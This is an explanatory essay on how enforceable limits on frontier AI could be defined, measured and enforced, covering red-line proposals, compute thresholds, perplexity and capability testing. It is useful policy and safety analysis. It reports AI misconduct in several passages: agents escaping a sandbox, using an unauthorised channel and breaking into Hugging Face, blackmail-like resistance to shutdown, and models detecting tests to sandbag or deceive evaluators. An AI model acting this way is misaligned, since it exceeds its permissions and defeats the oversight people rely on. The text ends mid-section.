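# Enforceable limits on AI development, and how the public can object when developers cross them

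## What a limit on AI development consists of

A limit on AI development is a rule that stops a developer from building, using or releasing an AI system past a stated point, or lets the developer pass that point only on stated conditions. By early December 2026, the leaders of two of the largest developers, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), had publicly asked for limits on their own industry. Neither company wants development to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than Amodei, with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As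 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. By contrast, The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted after the November midterm elections that President Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions, which sets up a clash with the incoming Democratic Congress.

The argument is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The models that qualify therefore change as AI improves. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but later models have overtaken it. A statute that uses the term also needs a numerical threshold, or an official with the power to decide which models count.

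### How a frontier model comes about

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of how a model is developed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The developer builds a large computer and uses it to pretrain a model on a vast, unsorted collection of data. During pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that later predictions are slightly better. The model's abilities emerge from this process without anyone programming them in. The developer then draws them out through finetuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

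Testing follows training, though in practice it also happens during it. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, before or without public release. Engineers use it for coding and research, some of it for the next model. The developer can then release the model by running it on its own servers, where it can cut off access later, or by publishing the weights, which it can't take back because anyone may already have a copy.

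A limit can apply at any of these stages, and the stage largely determines what it can prevent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a limit near the end of the sequence, with the government having the power to stop, or at least discourage, a developer from deploying a model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe. At that point there is a finished model to test, and a public release is hard to hide. But once the weights exist, a thief can steal them from the company's computers, and staff may use the model for months before any customer does. A rule that covers only release also doesn't apply to what happens during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe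 limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) recounts.

A limit on training applies earlier than a limit on release and prevents the model from existing. Somebody has to apply it before there is a finished model to examine, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of training progress. So a training limit has to rest on something that people can measure before or during training, such as training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text; lower is better). Abilities can also jump after pretraining ends. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning made models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. If the worry turns out to be mistaken, a training limit does more harm than a release limit, because the public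 loses the harmless uses of the model and safety researchers lose the chance to study it.

Training is also much harder for outsiders to see. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model. A sceptical commentator in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside the company would know, pointing out that nobody else saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins.

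By November, Amodei wanted the law to also apply before a model's release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block either step as well as a launch.

### Red lines, thresholds and superintelligence

A red line is a boundary that nobody is meant to cross, whatever the benefit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments signed by former heads of state and Nobel laureates, gives the example of handing an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which stated duties begin or work must stop. A developer may often pass one after showing that its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes for a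 series of thresholds. People confuse the two terms in public debate, but the difference would matter in a dispute, because good safeguards may be a developer's whole defence for passing a capability threshold but are no defence for crossing a red line.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking, though legal definitions differ. OpenAI wants evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, while Casar wants to outlaw it permanently. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The phrase may therefore now refer to any AI in a US government text.

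Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Nobody in this debate claims that it is fully under way, but AI already does much of the work. The Next Web reported in September, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that by OpenAI's own count its researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they work themselves. Amodei distinguishes this kind of help from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, and he wants speed limits to prevent the full version. Pachocki agrees that developers should avoid full automation, but he thinks the usual framing leaves out the possibility that AI could produce a burst of discoveries in one narrow area, pretraining methods, and that progress could leap ahead while people still ran everything else. If he is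 right, a limit that forbids only full automation could come too late.

### The five parts, and the drink-driving limit

An enforceable limit, on AI or on anything else, has five parts:

1. a line, in words or numbers clear enough that two honest people can agree on which side a case falls;
2. a measurement that shows where a given case stands;
3. an authority that sets the line, can order the measurement and decides whether a breach took place;
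4. a consequence for whoever commits the breach;
5. a channel through which outsiders can say that somebody crossed the line.

The blood-alcohol limit for drivers has all five. In most US states the line for drivers aged 21 or over is 0.08%, or 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Police take the measurement with a breath test or a blood sample. Several bodies share the authority, since legislators choose the number, police enforce it and courts convict. The consequences range from fines and a suspended licence to prison. As for the channel, anyone who sees a car weaving across the road can phone the police. The caller doesn't need to know how much the driver drank, because the police have the power to stop the car and measure.

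Blood alcohol limits for drivers are meant to prevent bad driving and the deaths it causes. Blood alcohol is a proxy for bad driving that is easy to measure but only loosely correlated with it. A driver just under the limit, at 0.07%, may drive dangerously, and one just over it, at 0.09%, may get home safely. A court can still convict the second driver because the offence is "illegal per se", meaning that the prosecutor has to prove only the reading, not bad driving. Canada addresses this imprecision with two parallel offences that carry identical penalties. One is driving over the limit. The other, which has no numerical threshold, is driving while alcohol or a drug impairs one's ability to drive.

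Lawmakers face the same tradeoff with AI. A limit on a number such as training compute or perplexity would give a court something definite to check, but these numbers measure danger only indirectly. Casar's phrase "too powerful for humans to control" describes the danger directly, but lawyers would argue for years over whether it fits a particular model. Canada's approach of using both a number and a general standard seems like a sensible starting point for AI too.

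The comparison with drivers also shows what a limit based on perplexity lacks. Crash records link blood alcohol to danger on the road, but Pachocki says he doesn't know what abilities the next stretch of progress in perplexity will bring. Drivers don't supply the breathalyser, whereas OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures on its own internal code, so third parties cannot check them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Alcohol's effect on the body also changes little over decades, while Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any AI standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two.

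Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, also asks what exactly the limits are, how anyone would measure and enforce them, and who would monitor compliance. Those questions cover the first four parts. OpenAI's November proposal answers them only partly. It has a possible measurement for the first limit but no figure, and it has no verifier or penalty. The fifth part should get more attention than it does, because inspectors can find breaches only in what they examine, and the first person to notice one may well be an employee or someone whose computer a model has just broken into.

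### Promises, "morally binding" pledges and law

A developer sets a voluntary limit for itself and can lift it. A legally binding limit rests on a statute, regulation, contract or treaty, and someone other than the developer can take action if the developer breaches it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "morally binding". A company that breaks a purely moral commitment may lose some of its reputation, but a court cannot enforce the commitment.

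In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries an analysis by a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official writes that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a sentence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* paraphrased the same four layers with "must" and "required", so a reader could easily miss how weak the original wording is.

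The accord includes little of what the five parts call for. Companies must monitor their models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, but the four layers set no capability level at which training must stop. Company staff and an outside auditor do the measuring and report to a committee of the company's own board, and the public has no way to take part.

Amodei makes the best case for voluntary limits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. One example in his favor is that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators (independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's) before anyone required it, and the accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

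Fauchet replies that a company with a stricter standard falls behind, so voluntary limits reward companies that ignore them. OpenAI describes the same pressure. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Fauchet's argument and the one it answers can both be true, since rivals will copy a practice that helps them hire but have much less reason to copy one that makes them lose their lead. Amodei doesn't rest his case on goodwill. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

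Some voluntary promises have partial legal backing. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its prospectus before its shares began trading in November. The Tech Trenches commentator acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The law may therefore punish a lie about the delay, even though no law required it. A legal duty does not guarantee much by itself either. Thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but cannot see how to specify one that a determined company would find hard to game.

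### Chronology

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from AI companies, and in May 2024 developers made further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In September 2025 the Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules that could block or reverse a release, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 6 September Pachocki argued for a slowdown, and on 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier. Trump and the six executives signed the accord on 29 September. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common capability limits, and on 30 November Amodei outlined a law and OpenAI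 called for limits on superintelligence.

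## What the proposed limits would forbid

Proposed limits on AI fall into four kinds. Some forbid people from using AI for certain purposes, and others forbid AI systems from behaving in certain ways. A third kind forbids developers from building a system with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A few proposals would forbid AI above a certain level of general ability, regardless of its use. The kind of limit determines whom it binds and how early anyone could notice a breach.

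### Four kinds of line

A ban on a use restricts what people may do with an AI system without requiring changes to the system itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests bans on the "delegation of nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions, to AI systems" and on using AI "for social scoring and mass surveillance". An inspector can't check compliance with either ban by testing a model, because the same model may be used to track a protester through a city and to count cars at a junction. Someone has to find out how the police or the army use it.

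A ban on a behaviour applies to what the system does, whether or not anyone told it to. The usual examples are copying itself and breaking into other people's computers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the Call, uses surveillance to explain how this differs from a ban on a use. A ban on the use forbids a person from directing an AI agent to track their neighbours, while a ban on the behaviour requires the agent to refuse to track them even when the user orders it to. The developer has to build in a refusal that withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

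A ban on a capability covers what a model is able to do, even if it refuses to do it. A model that knows how to make a virus more contagious but reliably declines to explain complies with a ban on the behaviour. It still breaches a ban on the capability, because a thief who stole the weights could retrain it to answer. The standard example of a capability ban comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese, American and other scientists agreed in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety. They wrote that no AI should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Developers and regulators can test a model for a capability before its release, but they can't test for how it will be used.

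A ban can also limit general ability without naming any particular skill. Casar's phrase "too powerful for humans to control" describes such a limit, but none of the Call's ten examples does. Volker Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came close in *HRC63*, his 7 September speech to the Human Rights Council, when he called AI "too powerful" if it "escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to prevent itself from being turned off". He asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines with independent verification. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes precedents for both of his examples: OpenAI's agents broke out in July, and more than one developer has published tests in which a model's behavior resembled blackmail.

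Türk's test is easy to understand, but a model may escape either because it is very capable or because its test environment is insecure. A careless developer's modest model could therefore count as too powerful while a much stronger model in a more secure environment would not. Also, nobody can apply the test until a model has escaped.

### The IDAIS statement, line by line

The IDAIS scientists proposed five red lines and said the list was not exhaustive. Small differences in the wording would determine the outcome of real cases.

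**Replication and improvement.** The first IDAIS line forbids any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it includes an AI that builds its own successor. A company that approved a project and left the AI to do all the rest would cross this line, because no human assisted. The Global Call credits Chinese and American scientists for its version, but it requires only "explicit human authorization", so the same company would comply. Unlike the IDAIS line, the Call would therefore allow the full automation that Amodei worries about, as long as a human authorized it.

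**Power seeking.** Under this limit, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". What that forbids depends almost entirely on the meaning of "unduly". The OECD essay asks whether giving a persuasive answer would count, or gathering more computing power for a harmless task. It suggests narrowing the definition to actions that leave the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. Testers could apply that definition more easily, but it would also forbid an agent from renting a hundred extra servers because its user wants a weather forecast sooner.

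**Weapons.** The line on weapons of mass destruction also forbids AI systems from violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The phrase "substantially increase" is hard to apply because it requires a comparison, and the statement gives no baseline or numerical threshold. Textbooks and search engines already help people, and a model that barely helps a trained chemist may greatly help a novice.

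**Cyberattacks.** The fourth line forbids AI that is "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Because the line applies to ability, a successful break-in like the one at Hugging Face is strong evidence against the model even if the damage was small. If the line applied only to completed attacks, OpenAI could have argued that the losses weren't serious.

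**Deception.** The last line forbids AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Such deception would undermine the tests on which the other four lines rely. This line is also the hardest to test, because a model that successfully deceives its examiners gets the same passing result as an honest one.

IDAIS wanted developers, rather than regulators, to carry the burden of proof. A developer would have to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists also asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

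*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers probably cannot meet that burden today for many current language models. Engineers often can't trace why a model produces a particular output. Even if they could, the analysis would probably show that the model does cross the line, because it learned by imitating people, and people do unsafe things. Jailbreaks add to the problem, because a low error rate on ordinary prompts means little when attackers search for prompts that make the model fail.

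The essay keeps the demand anyway. Nuclear regulators require an operator to prove that a plant has an extremely low probability of failure before it can run, even if the operator doesn't yet know how to build one that reliable. Applied literally to AI, this rule would keep many of today's models off the market until somebody found a way to prove such things about them, which is close to a moratorium. IDAIS accepts "rigorous empirical evaluations", which could be a much milder requirement. Whoever decides what evidence is convincing would in effect decide how strict all five lines are.

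### The Global Call and its deadline

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 individual signatories. By July 2026, more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They also include employees of companies the lines would bind, such as Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

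The signatories want an agreement by the end of 2026, with its limits already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. The campaign endorses no specific limit and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but it gives ten examples of what states might accept. Six concern uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and AI that passes itself off as human. The other four, which the organisers call behaviours, concern hacking, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that people cannot shut down after losing control of them.

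In the six months or so after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six domains came up independently at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is some evidence of common ground, but it's weaker than it sounds because the participants came to discuss red lines at the invitation of a campaign for them. Naming a domain also falls well short of defining a red line. Almost everyone supports children's safety, but that phrase doesn't specify what a developer must stop doing.

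The deadline looks very unlikely to be met as the signatories stated it. The organisers' own timetable was more modest, with the aim of securing one of two things by the end of 2026. These were a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers launching negotiations for a treaty. Either would have left the enforcement mechanisms for later. In September, with under four months to go, Türk was still asking governments "where is the action?" A resolution or ministerial statement could still come in December, but there is not enough time to reach a working agreement with inspectors and penalties.

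### What governments already forbid

A treaty would be easier to write if governments already banned the same things at home. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such bans in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer. The study excludes the United States, China and defence. Five researchers searched official texts in June and July 2026, using AI to help with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI.

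The collection contains 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result however it comes about. About half of the bans on uses (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities (roughly 5). No prohibition states a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Only one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with offensive cyber capability.

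These figures slightly overstate the gap because the study counts only rules that address general-purpose AI or its particular harms. Most countries already have criminal laws against hacking and making nerve gas. But a hacking law punishes the hacker and doesn't stop anyone from building a model that can hack.

Schwab and colleagues found that 27 of the 39 absolute bans specify no way of detecting violations, which is their most worrying finding for supporters of red lines. Absolute bans look the most like red lines, but they tend to sit in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or fear for one's reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors to watch for violations.

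Governments also describe the same danger, such as loss of control, in incompatible ways. The United Arab Emirates has ethics guidance against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales, in Australia, asks about limits on self-replication and about kill switches, while India wants a human to approve critical actions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when developers should not proceed. A developer could satisfy one of these and fail another, so a treaty negotiator couldn't simply copy out what they have in common.

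Schwab and colleagues contrast this national focus on uses with an international debate that is largely about capabilities. The contrast is right for weapons and hacking but weaker elsewhere, since six of the Call's ten examples are uses. The choice of countries may also explain part of the contrast. A government with no frontier developer on its territory can police the people who use AI there much more easily than the company that trains it abroad, so the same count in the United States or China might give a different result. One of the researchers works for The Future Society, which helped to lead the Call, but the result hardly favors the campaign.

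### Why a concrete line drifts from the danger

If few governments have written down a banned capability, one reason may be that it is hard to do well. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about this for AI that automates AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

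The interviewees agreed on the danger but disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. Field and colleagues had given them a fairly mild definition of a red line: a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments if somebody crosses it. This is closer to an alarm than to a permanent ban. Some of the doubters might have objected more strongly to a ban, though others might have liked its clarity.

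A forecasting researcher among them described the main difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A line such as "no AI may improve itself autonomously" describes the worry well, but nobody can tell when a company crosses it. One interviewee noted that even a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, optimises other software. Regulators could instead set the limit at a score of 80% on a set of research tasks, which everyone could check. But that limit could forbid a harmless model that reached 80% because its developer trained it on similar tasks, even though it still needed people for all the important decisions. It could also allow a dangerous model that scored only 60% but was so good at one thing, such as finding cheaper ways to train models, that it sped up progress enormously. Nobody has the equivalent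 of crash records to show how closely such a score tracks the danger.

People also disagreed about when to set limits. An interviewee who had left a frontier company thought a limit could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A researcher still working at a frontier company expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much happening. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control.

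Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, meaning compulsory reports on how far AI has automated research and more information for outsiders about internal deployment. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all participants favoured such measures. They are more cautious in their detailed results, where they mention five people who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. With 25 interviewees, many recruited through personal networks, the study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many hold each view. The interviews also took place almost a year before the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed some minds.

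### Absolute lines or managed risk

Capability thresholds belong to an approach called managed risk, which treats a danger as tolerable if the safeguards are good enough. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A true red line applies regardless of safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces that idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the premise that some risks are intolerable however well anyone manages them.

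Absolute limits are attractive mainly because they are hard to bargain away. One interviewee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". In an early 2026 dispute over its $200 million contract with the US Department of War, for example, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Global Call's organisers. Anyone could see what the company would have given up by agreeing. If the contract had allowed surveillance with "adequate" safeguards, the two sides could have argued about what that word meant, and the department would probably have found an expert to support its interpretation.

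Managed risk also assumes that someone can estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers do this by breaking a possible disaster into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them, a method that dates from a 1975 study of American reactors. It works when engineers can list in advance the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that nobody can do this yet for a general-purpose AI that operates in open-ended conditions. The EU's code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is. For now, a managed threshold depends largely on judgement, and the developer has most of the information.

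The best argument against absolute lines is the harm done by drawing one in the wrong place, which varies a great deal between the four kinds. The public loses almost nothing if AI is forbidden to launch nuclear weapons, because hardly anybody wants it to. Forbidding any model that could help to design a dangerous virus might do a lot of harm, since much of the same knowledge helps to design vaccines. A mistaken ban on general ability would do the most harm, because the public would lose every good use of the forbidden systems. This suggests absolute lines for the worst uses and for a few behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, and managed thresholds for most capabilities.

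Loss of control doesn't fit this division well. The ability involved is general and useful, which favours managing it, but a mistake might be permanent, which favours a ban. Supporters of a ban can reply that a government can lift a ban it imposed too early, whereas nobody can undo a loss of control. This is a good reply, but if officials lift a ban whenever it becomes burdensome, developers will learn to wait, and the ban will lose the credibility that was its main advantage. Officials could avoid some of this by writing down at the start what evidence would justify lifting the ban. They would then need an agreed standard for showing that a system is safe, which IDAIS's burden of proof also requires.

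## How to measure whether a system has reached a limit

To impose or lift a limit, officials need a measurement that both developers and their critics accept. Most proposals use training compute, capability tests or perplexity. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they leave the least time to act, because most can be run only on a trained model.

### Training compute

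Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

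Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. The EU would presume that the model carries systemic risk, while California's law on frontier models wouldn't cover it.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which complicates the arithmetic. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 200 billion at a time, its training compute is still 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 9 × 10²⁵, so a rule has to specify which parameter count to use.

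Compute is a useful measure because the model can't influence the figure and large data centres are hard to hide. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that tracking compute and energy use could make international inspections workable.

Compute thresholds become outdated because the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. Suppose researchers find a training method that gives equally good results with a third of the compute. A developer could then match the model above with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under both thresholds, without trying to evade them. Legislators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would then have to supervise more and more developers, because more can afford the smaller amount.

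Computation after training makes training compute an even less reliable proxy. A model needs about 2N operations for each token it writes, or 4 × 10¹¹ in this example, so a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning first takes a hundred times as many operations and may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

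Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. It is a form of training, so a law can count it, but an estimate based only on pretraining data leaves it out. This omission matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The acceleration began in about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models rose and developers focused more on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the acceleration, but it fits the worry that AI systems increasingly gain ability in stages that a count of pretraining compute misses.

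Compute therefore seems better suited to screening models than to setting the limit itself. It gives regulators an easy way to choose which models to examine, but they still have to examine those models to determine whether any has reached the limit.

### Capability tests

To turn a worry such as "this model could break into a company" into a capability threshold, evaluators first work out how the harm would happen and which steps people find hardest. They write tasks that resemble those steps and measure how well skilled people do on them. Then they choose the score at which they will treat the model as having the ability. All of this takes judgement, so two competent teams could easily choose different scores.

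A tripwire is an ability whose appearance triggers a response planned in advance, such as a pause in training until security improves. A limit evaluation is a test demanding and realistic enough that a model failing it very probably lacks the tripwire ability. For hacking, an easy-to-run quiz can serve as an early warning, because a model that knows nothing about computer security is unlikely to break into a computer system. Once models pass the quiz, evaluators need a limit evaluation, such as having the model attack a replica of a company's network.

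Even a good test gives an uncertain result if it has few tasks. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a set of 20 break-in tasks and the model solves nine. Its score of 45% is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. The evaluators can't tell whether the model's true success rate is above or below the threshold, so a cautious developer would act well before the score reaches 50%.

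Abrupt progress is another reason for a margin. For more than a year, OpenAI tested its models on unsolved math problems. Pachocki writes that when it upgraded to a stronger model, groundbreaking results began to come one after another. If a dangerous ability improved in the same way, a model could be far above a threshold even though its predecessor was well below it.

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't try hard enough. If it succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. Even 30 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%. Better prompts, better tools and a little extra training can also raise the score. Evaluators call the search for these improvements elicitation, and someone who steals the model's weights can continue it for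 years after the official test ends.

Developers don't bring out every ability equally. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus but has other priorities. A low score in a field may therefore reflect how little effort the developer put into that field. Developers usually want high scores to show customers, but a capability threshold gives them a reason to want low ones, which they can easily get by testing less thoroughly.

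A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. Either way, it could pass a test it should fail. In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of when they are in evaluation or training, and today's main methods of auditing alignment (whether a model tries to do what people want) to deteriorate further. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that a model writes out, but this depends on the reasoning being readable and honest, which is becoming harder to count on. They can also train a copy briefly on correct solutions and see whether its score rises more than so little training would explain.

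The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows another way a narrow test can mislead. Exame reported that an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack. Pachocki notes that the agents respected a boundary against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). They still did other things outside their task and against the spirit of their training, but they would have passed a test that checked only for social engineering. The break-in also shows why limit evaluations are risky to run, because a realistic hacking test needs a capable attacker, and the test environment may not contain it.

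Safety tests can still change what a developer does. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI abandoned the release of a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model in September after the successor performed worse on safety tests. But the company made that decision itself, and no outside rule set how bad the result had to be to stop a release.

Capability tests also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Pachocki writes in his essay for OpenAI that benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, because models scored near the top. Tests named in a law could become useless in the same way within a few years. This is a large part of why he wants a more general measure.

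### Perplexity

To measure perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a text that it didn't see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator records the probability of the token that actually comes next. Then:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, not the number of parameters, and p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

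If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125, the probability of the whole text is their product, 1 in 128. The natural logarithms of the four probabilities add up to −4.852. Dividing that sum by four and reversing the sign gives 1.213, and exp(1.213) is 3.36, which is the model's perplexity on the text.

Now suppose another developer's tokenizer (the software that cuts up text) splits the same text into eight shorter tokens, and that developer's model also gives the whole text a probability of 1 in 128. The two models predicted the text equally well. But 4.852 divided by eight is 0.607, so the second model's perplexity is only 1.83. It looks much better because its tokenizer split the text into more tokens.

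Bits per byte removes this difference by dividing by the text's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. A probability of 1 in 128 corresponds to 7 bits, because 2⁷ is 128. If the text occupies 14 bytes, both models score 7/14, or 0.5 bits per byte.

thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that developers might need to report bits per byte. Suleyman also said they would need different test data. Changing the unit doesn't help if one company tests its model on computer code and another on novels, because some texts are much more predictable than others.

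### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI publishes logarithms of perplexity, which correspond to the 1.213 and 0.607 in the example above. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the figures come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it kept out of training. The table lists the levels Pachocki discusses. The percentages show the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token at each level, assuming natural logarithms.

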